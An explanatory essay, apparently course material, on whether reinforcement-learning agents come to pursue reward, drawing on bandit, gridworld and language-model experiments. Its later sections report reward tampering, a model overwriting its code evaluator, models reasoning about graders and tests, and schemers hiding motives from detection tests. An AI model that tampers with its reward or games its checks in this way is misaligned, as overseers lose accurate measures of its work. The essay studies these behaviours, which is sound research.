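Duan and colleagues tested the network on bandits with random payoff probabilities. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, it collected 6.7 rewards on average, compared with 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians devised for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 439, fewer than the Gittins index's 464. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to copy that strategy's choices, so it could represent a better policy than reinforcement learning had found.

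In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then tested it on new ones with its weights fixed. Their best training configuration did better than two standard bandit algorithms but worse than the Gittins index. In the control that matters most for teaching, they removed only the reward input, and performance dropped to chance.

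One toy agent is trained on an eleven-armed bandit with five pulls per episode. Nine arms give a reward of 1, and a target arm, which changes between episodes, gives 5. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that the target is arm 2. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average, while any other arm gives 1.4. The trained agent still pulls the eleventh arm first, then pulls the target arm four times.

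It is natural to describe this agent as giving up reward now to get more later, and the striving account predicts its behaviour very well. But a class should also look at what the agent does with the number it receives. The agent uses the eleventh arm's reward to identify which arm to pull next, so 0.9 is no better than 0.2 there.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested this reading on tasks small enough for a classroom. In one, one of two arms gives a reward on every pull and the other never does. The recurrent agent tries an arm at random, then pulls the right one for the remaining nine pulls, so its total reward averages 9.5. The other task is a corridor with a goal at one end, which the agent searches for in the first episode and walks straight to in the second.

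They then trained a comparison agent, clearing its memory after every episode but telling it which task it was in from the second episode on. It learned and behaved much like the recurrent agent. Alver and Precup conclude that the recurrent agent's hidden state holds a belief about which task it is in, and that reward is evidence for this belief. Remembering the task is enough to explain these results, although the two networks may not compute the same thing. It also explains why an agent can respond flexibly to reward within the tasks it trained on but hardly at all outside them. In earlier work they cite, an agent that had trained only on making a simulated ant run forwards could not adapt when the reward was for running backwards.

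Early exploration is weaker evidence of far-sighted reward-seeking than it seems, since an agent may explore only because it is unsure which option is best. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents that had learned to adapt to their own results tried different arms of a three-armed bandit before settling down, without any bonus for exploring. They still did so when training gave no weight to reward from later episodes, which surprised the researchers.

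Language models can also play bandits without any change to their weights, if the prompt lists the results so far. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 100 choices between two planets, one with gold on 75% of visits and the other on 25%. At the setting with the least random output, the models chose the better planet 95% to 98% of the time, while the win-stay agent would choose it only 75% of the time. But after a loss, DeepSeek and Gemini switched only 1% or 2% of the time, and GPT-4.1 10%. When both planets had gold on 25% of visits, the models still chose mostly one planet in at least nine runs out of ten.

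The models use the results in the prompt, but early luck fixes their choice, much as it did for the policy-gradient agents with tied levers. Because the prompt told the models to find as many gold coins as possible, their pursuit of coins is evidence that they can use feedback to follow an instruction. It doesn't settle whether training gave them any interest in reward.

### A planner and its model of reward

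Unlike these agents, a planning agent needs to work out in advance what an action will bring. For example, it might be at a junction where the left corridor leads to a red room with a box that gives a reward of 1, and the right corridor leads to a blue room with a box that gives a reward of 0.2. The planner stores a map of the corridors and an estimate of the reward in each box, both learned from experience. Before every move, it follows each corridor on the map, looks up the estimate at the end, and chooses the route with the higher estimate. Part of this agent's policy therefore computes which action will bring reward.

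A teacher can edit the model to show that the planner uses it to choose moves. If the teacher changes the stored estimate for the blue box from 0.2 to 2, the planner turns right on its next move, without any new experience. If the teacher instead reverses the map, the planner also turns right, this time expecting to reach the red box.

A Q-learner also acts on forecasts of reward, but it reacts differently because it has a separate forecast for each corridor. Raising its forecast for the blue box leaves its forecast for the right corridor at 0.2, so it keeps turning left until a chance visit to the blue room updates the corridor's forecast. A REINFORCE policy has no forecast to edit. This experiment distinguishes the three methods far better than stopping the reward does.

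However, the real blue box still gives a reward of 0.2. If the planner moves each estimate halfway towards the reward it receives, two visits lower the inflated estimate from 2 to 1.1 and then to 0.65, and the planner goes back to the red room. With learning off, it keeps going to the blue room forever. The planner maximizes the reward in its model, and only continued learning keeps that reward close to the one in the world.

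Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, take this further by putting the reward rule inside the world. Their agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. Two parameters, each −1 or +1, set the rewards for a rock and a diamond, and the agent can flip either parameter by standing on its tile. The designer wants diamonds, but the rule starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. Visiting a cell marked "user" corrects the rule.

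What the best possible planner does on this grid depends on which reward it uses to score a plan.

| The planner scores a plan by | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will receive, under whatever rule then applies | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Today's rule, while foreseeing that a later rule would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
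| Today's rule, as if no later change could affect its actions | Leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Its best estimate of what the user intends | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |

All four agents plan and use a reward function, but only the first tampers with it to get more reward. So a class can know that an agent plans without knowing whether it would press a reward button. The table is based on optimal behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimizes a reward signal. They set aside the question of whether training would produce the first agent or one of the others.

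### A cell that raises the recorded reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes trained agents that encountered a cell of this kind. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and at every step each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and when the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. A second score, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that are actually watered.

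Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each, one with A2C, a policy-gradient method, and the other with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning. Both learned to use the bucket and got high reward while neglecting the plants. The training took a good deal of tuning, and the results leave out the worst quarter of the runs, so a class that builds the grid from scratch shouldn't expect the agents to learn this the first time.

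Students will probably say that the agent cheats, but Leike and colleagues ask how it could know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters everything at once. In the training program, the bucket works like a lever with a high reward. The A2C agent learns to go there for the same reason that the lever agent learned to pull left, and it needs no idea of reward to do so. The run shows that an agent trained without planning is not necessarily safe from a reward button, but it cannot distinguish the two accounts on its own, since both predict this result.

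The same collection includes a boat race in which the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Both agents learned to step back and forth over one tile instead of going round the track. The recorded reward in this case is exactly what the designer programmed. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" only for interference with how reward is measured, which covers the bucket example but not the boat race.

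An agent learns about such a cell only if it reaches the cell while exploring. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of seven cells, with the task at the right end and a reward button at the left. Reaching either one ends the episode, and the program records 1 for the task and 5 for the button. A single parameter sets the chance of moving right in every cell.

| Chance of moving right | Episodes that end at the button |
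|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 90% | 1 in 730 |
| 99% | about 1 in 970,000 |

An untrained agent presses the button in half of its episodes and soon learns to go there. If the teacher first trains it with the button disconnected until it moves right 90% of the time, and only then connects the button, there is an 87% chance that it won't press it in the next hundred episodes. A single press can change everything, though. With a baseline of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, even the shortest walk to the button cuts the chance of moving right to about 75%, and the button then ends roughly one episode in thirty. Two classes with identical code could therefore come away with opposite lessons about whether agents tamper with their reward. (The same thing may happen in much larger systems: Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these gridworlds into text and found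 that language models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones.)

Other experiments also show that agents can strongly favor a shortcut once they find it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a Q-learner got stuck on a tile that reported a false reward. Its average observed reward was 0.92, but its average true reward was less than 0.01. Tampering can be attractive even when the reward is bounded, as in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which rewarded agents for staying satiated. On a grid with a key and a locked door, 71 of 80 runs solved the task, but only 2 did when the same runs had an additional action for tampering. This comparison is a good model for a classroom, because without the runs that lack the tampering action, students can't tell an agent that prefers tampering from one that never learned to open the door.

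An agent that walks to a button may have learned only "go left", like the gridworld agents that kept walking to the corner where the coin used to be. To train an agent that looks for whatever raises its reward, the teacher has to move the button between tasks and give the agent a memory and its last reward as an input. Alver and Precup's corridor task already does this. They call the rewarded end a goal, but calling it a reward button would not have changed the training program. With its weights frozen, their agent searches both ends for the reward, and next time it goes straight there.

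### The objection from planning

Critics can use these agents to make a strong case against the selection account. Turner limited the claim to policy-gradient methods without planning, and it fits the simple lever agent. But some of the most successful reinforcement learning systems do plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, uses the rules of the game to search through possible continuations. A neural network, trained on self-play games to predict the winner, scores the positions where the search stops. If the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result instead.

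With enough search, the program would choose moves by their true results despite the network's mistakes. Programs of this kind are known for giving up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes the win more certain, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin. A program that had only learned habits that usually go with winning, such as capturing pieces, would do this less readily. On this view, reward can still be the program's target even though the network only estimates it.

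We also can't tell from the training method alone whether an agent will respond to reward. Wang and colleagues gave their recurrent network a two-step task. It first chooses action A or B. Each action usually leads to its own place, but a quarter of the time it leads to the other action's place. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which is which changes between episodes. Suppose the agent takes A, lands in the place B usually leads to, and gets a reward. Simple reinforcement would make A more likely. An agent that uses its knowledge of the routes would switch to B, and the network tended to do this with its weights fixed. A policy-gradient method without planning had thus produced an agent that behaves like a planner, though Wang and colleagues warn that the pattern has other possible explanations.

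Defenders of the selection account have two replies. The first is that reinforcement produced these agents too. Training updated the recurrent network's weights to favour certain responses in certain situations, including responses to the reward input, because these raised total reward. This is true, so the selection account still holds as a description of training, but it doesn't follow that the trained agent takes no account of reward, as many learners infer.

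The other reply is that some planners choose by estimated value, not by reward itself. AlphaZero's search usually stops long before the end of the game, so its moves depend on the network's predictions. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, the program will steer toward it, just as the planner with the edited estimate went to the blue room. This matters most when learning has stopped, since nothing then corrects the estimate. Critics can answer that training corrects such errors in positions that come up often, and that deeper search corrects others, so the difference between value and reward shrinks as the system improves. This seems right for a game with fixed rules. But the program is then pursuing a win on the board. Its search covers only legal moves, none of which changes how the result is recorded, so even perfect play can't show whether it would choose the win or the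 recorded number if the two differed. Everitt and colleagues' grid would show this, because the two differ inside the planner's own model.

Students therefore can't tell what a policy computes from the update rule alone. The same rule produced an agent that always pulls left and an agent that follows its last reward, because their inputs and training tasks differed. To find out which kind of agent they have, students need to change its reward input, edit its stored estimates if it has any, or read its weights.

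## Whether the toy lessons hold for language models

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of existing text, a stage called pretraining. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to prompts and a checking program or another model scores them. An update much like REINFORCE then makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely. Here the text so far is the situation, and each token is an action.

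The mathematics of the levers therefore carries over to language models with few changes. But a language model has billions of shared parameters, and it has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives any reward.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model for which the two-lever picture is nearly correct. They took a small model, Gemma 3 1B, and 375 easy multiple-choice science questions, and presented each question under two labels, A and B. For each question and label, they wrote one reply as "Alice" and one as "Bob", each opening with the name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After being trained to imitate these 1,500 examples, the model opened as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, under either label.

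Reinforcement learning then used only questions with label A. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the name earned nothing. Averaged over five random seeds, accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model opened almost every reply as Alice, and Alice refuses under label B. Because the questions are identical under both labels, the model can't have lost the knowledge needed to answer them. Training only on label B had the reverse effect, raising accuracy under label B and lowering it under label A.

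If Alice went from half of the replies to nearly all, accuracy under label A should have roughly doubled, and 0.63 is well short of that. This happened because the test always took the model's most probable token, so a name that was only slightly more probable than the other was chosen every time. In preliminary runs that sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

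We can treat the two names as levers. Under label A, choosing Alice gives a reward of about 0.6 and choosing Bob gives none, so Proposition 2.1 predicts that the model will come to choose Alice. Explaining the collapse under label B also requires shared parameters, as in the lamp and fan example. The model could have answered every question by opening as Alice under A and as Bob under B. But rewards under label A never pushed it towards that combination, and its choice of name hardly depended on the label, so the shift towards Alice under A carried over to B.

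The result survived several variations:

- A much larger model, Gemma 3 27B, went from 46% to 92% under the trained label and from 44% to 0 under the other.
- When the unhelpful style gave the next letter after the correct one instead of refusing, accuracy under the untrained label fell to 0.15 instead of 0.
- In another version the styles had no names, and one reasoned in English while the other reasoned in Chinese. Training under label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95%, and correct answers there fell from 55% to 11%.

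Training more often on newer questions doesn't necessarily help. In one version the labels were years, and each style answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 moved the model from one cutoff to the next, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can select among policies a language model already contains, but much weaker evidence that it usually works this way. The researchers planted the policies, made them conflict, and had each reply display which one was active. Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to make the setup more natural in several respects at once. A class that sees only Alice and Bob may also conclude that training can never build anything new.

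### Two motives with one learning curve

Alice and Bob earn different rewards in training, so training can favour one over the other. Geodesic modelled a case where reward doesn't separate aligned from misaligned behaviour. The model contains three "cognitive patterns", each with some probability of succeeding at the task. An ineffective pattern mostly fails. An aligned pattern, directed at helping the user, and a misaligned one, directed at getting a high score, both mostly succeed in training. In new situations the aligned pattern still succeeds, but the misaligned one mostly fails.

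Training adjusts only the weights of the patterns. A pattern's average reward is its chance of success in training, so this is the bandit with two equal levers and a worse one. Suppose the two effective patterns succeed 90% of the time and the ineffective one 10%, and that the misaligned pattern's success rate drops to 10% in new situations. With exact average updates, two mirrored starts give the results below.

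| | Mostly aligned at the start | Mostly misaligned at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shares (ineffective, aligned, misaligned) | 80%, 15%, 5% | 80%, 5%, 15% |
| Final shares | 1%, 96.5%, 2.5% | 1%, 2.5%, 96.5% |
| Success in training, start to end | 26% to 89% | 26% to 89% |
| Success in new situations at the end | 87% | 12% |

The two learning curves are identical at every step, so the runs can't be distinguished by their reward. The lead among the effective patterns has grown from 3:1 to nearly 40:1, but the reward did not determine which pattern was ahead.

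I expect students to find this more surprising than anything the levers do, but the result depends on an exact tie. Geodesic mentions that the tie could break if a scheming motive sometimes makes the model defect during training, which would lower that motive's reward and let the honest motive overtake it from far behind. The tie could also break the other way, by Christiano's argument that a motive aimed at the score may get slightly more reward than one aimed at the task.

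### Training on coin tosses

If the training program sets the reward by coin toss, regardless of the model's reply, the average policy gradient is exactly zero. The toss is independent of the reply, so the reward drops out of the average, just as a constant baseline does.

Individual updates are not zero, so each run still wanders, although the updates have no preferred direction. The same thing happened when the levers' reward stopped and the baseline stayed at 1.

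*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that, surprisingly, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 percentage points on a standard set of problems, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The training method was GRPO, which scores a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

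With a fair coin, the advantages are still symmetrical around zero after that division, so it isn't the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in both PPO and GRPO. These methods often make several updates from one batch of replies, and they compare each token's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio of new to old leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, clipping cancels any further push in the same direction.

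A token with an old probability of 0.9 has clipping limits of 0.72 and 1.08. Its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only block decreases. A token at 0.1 has limits of 0.08 and 0.12, and it can reach both. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so blocking only the downward pushes on likely tokens tends to make them even more likely.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this on a bandit with two arms that were equally good on average. REINFORCE favoured neither arm, but GRPO favoured whichever arm the policy was more likely to choose at the start. A class can repeat the experiment as long as the program makes several updates per batch, because with only one update every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

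They also trained Qwen models on mathematics with random rewards. Performance stayed flat with two methods that follow the policy gradient more faithfully, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

A bias towards likely tokens doesn't explain why the answers would get better. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen already had a useful habit of reasoning in code without running it. The share of replies with this kind of reasoning grew from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which may lack habits worth amplifying, often gained nothing.

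Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also trained with coin-toss rewards. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that the contamination research gave models the first 60% of each test problem and found that Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

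Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both explanations. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful learning signal, although it makes the model's output less varied. Less variety alone didn't guarantee better answers. They report gains in Llama and another model family as well. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

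An uninformative reward gives the plain policy gradient no direction on average, but a particular run can still drift, and a practical algorithm can itself push the policy in a particular direction. The slogan "no informative reward, no change" is therefore wrong as it stands. It would also be a mistake to teach the Qwen result as proof that reward hardly matters, because the gains largely vanished on a newer mathematics exam.

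### What pretraining changes

Unlike the lever agent, a language model has been trained on textbooks about reinforcement learning, discussions of cheating programs and stories about machines that crave reward. It can produce the thought "what would the grader like?" before it receives any reward, and if that thought leads to higher scores, reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

In the mixture model, suppose a model reasons about the grader in one attempt in twenty and about the task in the rest. If the average reward is 0.85 for reasoning about the grader and 0.80 for reasoning about the task, the two become equally common after about 250 average updates at a learning rate of 1. If the model never reasons about the grader, training cannot amplify that reasoning, although it may still build it from other parts.

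This undermines Turner's 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training to become a system's main goal, but that a system wouldn't yet know about reward at that stage. Turner has since withdrawn the argument for language models and now considers reward-seeking more likely, for two reasons besides their early knowledge of reward. A model that has read that clever AIs always pursue reward may come to see itself as a clever AI and pursue reward too. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

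### Gaming the task or pursuing the reward

Turner still defends the main claim, that reinforcement learning won't produce systems whose primary aim is reward. Language models often cheat, for example by writing a program that prints the expected test results instead of solving the problem. Some critics take this behavior, called reward hacking, as proof that reward is the target after all.

Turner replies that the term covers two different things. One is specification gaming, such as the hard-coded test results. The other is reward optimization, in which the model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks almost everything researchers have seen so far is specification gaming.

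The distinction is sound but hard to apply. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to tell these cases apart, and that researchers have hardly tested forms of reward optimization that don't involve tampering.

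There is some evidence on tampering. In 2024, Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Turner counts 8 cases in about 33,000 trials, but Denison and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported 45 attempts in 32,768 trials, which is still fewer than one in 700. Turner takes the rarity as support for the claim. It is evidence against a strong and general drive to tamper, but a model may also refrain because the idea rarely comes up, like the corridor agent that almost never reached the button.

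When tampering occurs during training and is rewarded, training can make it very common. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. This is consistent with reward optimization but doesn't establish it, because the model had trained in the same setting where overwriting was rewarded, as the gardening agent had with its bucket. Testing whether the model optimizes for reward would require observing it in other settings.

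Turner's predictions ask for exactly that. Turner expects no published result to show a system that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, it chooses reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
- The preference arose from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that promote reward-seeking.
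- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself.

A second prediction also requires that the preference not come simply from text about AI in the model's training data. Researchers could show this, for example, with a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

These conditions are specific, but the last is hard to meet. A model that always works out what its grader will like, and writes that, would not meet it if it did not interfere with the grader. Finnveden's argument about human ratings concerned this kind of model.

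### The case for fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places such models in a larger family of AIs that aim at whatever gets their behaviour strengthened or selected, or at something very close to that. A fitness-seeker might aim to get a high score from the grader, to get a high reward on the current episode, or to be the model the company deploys.

Training might favor a goal like "score well" for two reasons. The goal is simple and applies in every training task, so training can strengthen it everywhere, whereas "write tidy code" helps only with code. It is also direct, while a schemer, which seeks reward only to gain power later, needs an extra step of reasoning that doesn't improve its score in training and might fade.

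Several fitness-seekers can behave identically in training. One of them cares about the reward on the whole episode, another only about the return that follows its current action,

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots,$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end, and Redwood Research treats the two quantities as equal in that case. The two motives would then earn equal reward on every task, and the reward could not choose between them, just as in the Geodesic model.

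Clipping can create a difference between wanting reward and wanting to be selected. Once an action's probability reaches the edge of its clipping range, a higher reward doesn't strengthen the action further in that round. If an agent took large risks for an enormous reward, the excess wouldn't make its behaviour any more likely to be selected, so training could favour an agent that cared about reward only up to a point, or one that cared about being selected.

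Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to detect reward-seekers, which gives the model a real offer of control over its own training on an isolated computer and checks whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should accept, but it may not believe the offer. A model that wants to be deployed would refuse in order to avoid suspicion. Instead of removing the motive, training against the test could also teach the model to hide it.

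The argument gives good reasons to take these motives seriously, but it doesn't show that they are common. Redwood Research calls their emergence "far from certain" and notes that some training techniques can help well-intentioned motives earn nearly as much reward. It also sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models. Barzdukas and colleagues cite March 2026 work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, which reports models reasoning about whether they are being trained or tested and which behaviour the likely grader would score best.

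That matters for the toy lessons because reasoning about graders has now been observed, so training can amplify it. It is still unclear, for the reasons Turner gives, whether the model cares about the grade or merely considers it. Incidents in which AI agents have cheated or broken rules during tests leave the same doubt, since they show what the agents did more clearly than why they did it.

Turner and Redwood Research disagree less than it seems. A model that reliably tailors its writing to its grader but never tampers with the reward signal would fit Redwood's broad category and still be consistent with Turner's predictions. They disagree more about what to expect from stronger systems, which no current experiment can settle.

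### Which lessons carry over

The lesson that transfers best is that payoff and starting frequency both matter. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi survey, trained models on arithmetic with a checker deliberately designed to also accept wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, presumably because a model that already solves most problems gets more reward by solving them.

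The size of the damage followed the trigger's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The same product sets the average update for a bandit arm, and here it predicted the behaviour of a large network with shared parameters.

Luck carries over too. In another experiment in the survey, a language model acted as the judge and sometimes accepted worthless replies. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty replies that the judge marked as correct. As with the equal levers, a single run would have given a misleading picture. (The evidence has a narrow base, however. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.)

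With language models, too, the training program uses the reward to adjust the model, and equal rewards still give no basis for distinguishing between motives. But a language model, unlike the lever agent, can think about reward, and a teacher who moves from levers to language models should tell the class so.

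## What people infer when they watch an agent learn

Students usually first see these agents as a small figure moving on a screen, and they form a view of what it is doing before anyone explains the update rule. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people what they inferred from watching alone. Participants imagined they were teaching the agent but could not intervene, so their expectations couldn't alter its behaviour.

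### An elf on a frozen lake

In the first study, nine people watched videos of a Q-learning agent on Frozen Lake, a standard gridworld in which an elf crosses ice to reach a goal while avoiding holes. Five were students who had already encountered reinforcement learning, and four had no background in it. After a short introduction, they said aloud what they thought was happening. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes, and the interviewers had prepared two questions about what was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it was doing what it was doing.

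Hilpert and colleagues isolated 264 statements and found four common themes.

| Theme | Statements | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | It wants to get through as quickly as possible |
| Knowledge | 36 | It has memorized which tiles to avoid |
| Decision making | 50 | It is working through the rows by a system |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | It is matching actions to situations |

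These add up to 127, less than half of the total. Perception and feelings also came up, but too rarely to form themes of their own.

Some observers said the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward contained nothing about safety. Someone who believes this will still predict most of the agent's moves correctly. In the standard game, reaching the exit earns 1 and falling into a hole ends the episode with no reward, so training favours routes that keep clear of the holes. The belief would fail if the designer turned one hole into a tunnel to the exit. Someone who held it would expect the agent to keep avoiding that hole, but further training would teach the agent to enter it.

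Hilpert and colleagues thought that the human-like elf, the question about its brain, and people's habit of explaining unfamiliar things in familiar terms might have encouraged such readings. They also found that people who watched six short clips made about three times as many statements as people who watched two full-length videos. With nine participants the ratio is rough, but it suggests that viewers say more when there are pauses.

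### Two robots with chores

The second study had 34 participants, recruited online, and two tasks. For the first task, the researchers redrew the frozen lake as a room. A cone-shaped robot replaced the elf, vases replaced the holes, and two patches of dirt gave extra reward. In the second task, a robot arm pushed a box of medicine across a table to where a patient could reach it. The arm learned with DDPG, a method that uses neural networks, and its reward depended on distance, with a large bonus for delivery.

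Before each task, participants read what the robot was supposed to do and what earned it reward. They then watched clips from early, middle and late training and answered an open question about each theme after every clip. With four questions on each of six clips, the 34 participants gave 816 responses, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements.

Participants also estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates rose through training on both tasks. They put the cleaning robot ahead at first and the arm ahead later, which matched the learning curves the researchers calculated from reward. So people can see that an agent is improving, and even which of two agents is learning faster.

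Their explanations of how the robots improved are more questionable. They described robots that remembered where the vases stood, calculated the right path or split the room into quadrants. They explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases.

The goals they named fell into four groups: completing the task, doing it well (quickly, accurately or safely), learning about the surroundings, and having no goal. None of these is about obtaining reward, although everyone had just read what the robot was rewarded for. Some people instead mentioned reward as a learning mechanism, saying that the robot learned from positive and negative feedback. A bare gridworld may therefore not suggest the strict form of the striving account, in which the agent wants reward. Viewers see an agent that strives for the exit or a clean floor, and a lesson directed only at the belief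 that agents want reward would not address that.

The questions partly shaped the answers, though. "What goals do you think the robot has?" prompts viewers to name a goal, and the briefing had already supplied several. Participants rated all four themes as relevant at every stage, but the questionnaire had listed those themes for them. A few participants resisted the suggestion of goals, including one who doubted that the robot had any goal in mind.

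Participants still interpreted the agent in human-like terms with the cone icon and without the "brain" question. It is unknown whether these changes made such interpretations less common, because the icon, wording, story, tasks and participants all differed between the two studies. One investigator did most of the coding, and Hilpert and colleagues suggest that later work check how well independent coders agree.

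### When learning looks like failure

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, re-examined these responses for misunderstandings and added 204 responses about how participants would have taught the robots. They found that observers often mistake exploration for randomness, aimlessness or a complete absence of learning. Observers also overlook gradual progress. When the robot made another error on its third attempt, one observer thought it had gained knowledge and then lost it. Others thought the robot had fixed on a lesser goal, such as avoiding furniture, and got stuck there.

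These patterns are useful to know, but some observers were closer to the truth than the paper suggests. An exploring agent does choose some of its moves at random. One participant said that the robot wasn't really deciding anything, "just kinda doing stuff until something works". This describes REINFORCE early in training rather well, except that it leaves out how the update then makes whatever worked more likely.

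The videos also made learning hard to see. They replayed policies that the researchers had saved at intervals, every 500 episodes for the cleaning robot, so the agents learned between the attempts on screen, not during them.

Even in a live demonstration, students can miss that the agent has learned. With a baseline of 0.5, the lever agent learns from an unrewarded first pull on the right, but the class sees a failure, and there is still a 38% chance that the agent will repeat it on the next pull.

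Hilpert and colleagues propose to make the hidden learning visible with a signal that they call Insight, after the "aha" moment in human learning. It uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between what a Q-learner forecast and what its latest step suggests:

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q' - Q.$$

Here Q is the forecast for the action just taken, r is the reward that followed, Q′ is the forecast for the next action, and γ is the discount on later reward. The signal is the average size of this error over the last few steps (five in the experiment), regardless of whether the surprise was good or bad. In a simulated version of the cleaning task, the signal peaked around rewards at first, but the peak moved back towards the start of the route as training continued. The evaluation used only simulations, so it does not show whether the signal corrects anyone's misunderstanding.

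A class should be careful with it for another reason. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the agent's forecast has settled at the correct value, 0.8. Each win still misses the forecast by 0.2 and each loss by 0.8, so the average error stays at

$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32.$$

The screen would keep displaying insights for an agent that had nothing left to learn. The name also makes it easier to think of the agent as human-like, a view that a lesson on the selection account tries to weaken. That isn't a flaw in a tool meant to help people teach robots.

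### Rewards as messages

How people give rewards also shows what they think rewards do. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet. The child might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the right thing to do because the parents rewarded it. In the first case the child treats the candy as an incentive, and in the second as a message. A REINFORCE agent can learn without drawing either conclusion.

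To find out which kind of learner people have in mind, Ho and colleagues asked them to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. Each dog was supposed to walk from the bottom left corner up the side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, without entering the garden on the other four tiles. Participants saw 24 isolated moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each one on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

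Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. Going straight to the house takes four moves and earns 4. But the dog can also walk three moves along the path, turn down through the garden and step back out at the start, which earns

$$1+1+1-1-1+1=2.$$

The dog can then go home with a total reward of 6, or walk another lap first. A dog that reads the rewards as messages goes home, while one that maximizes their sum keeps walking in circles.

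Of 39 participants, 36 created at least one profitable loop, many by praising both the step forward and the step back. The six-move loop was worth 1.20 on average. In a second version with 80 participants, half had a scale with only physical labels, such as a tap or a biscuit, and half had one with only verbal labels, such as scolding or praise. The labels made hardly any difference, as 36 of 40 people created loops with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

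A teacher could still prevent the problem by no longer praising the dog once it knows the way. When participants trained a single dog programmed to improve regardless of feedback, they reduced their rewards for steps along the path. After seven perfect days these rewards were still positive, but the total reward for the six-move loop was no longer clearly positive.

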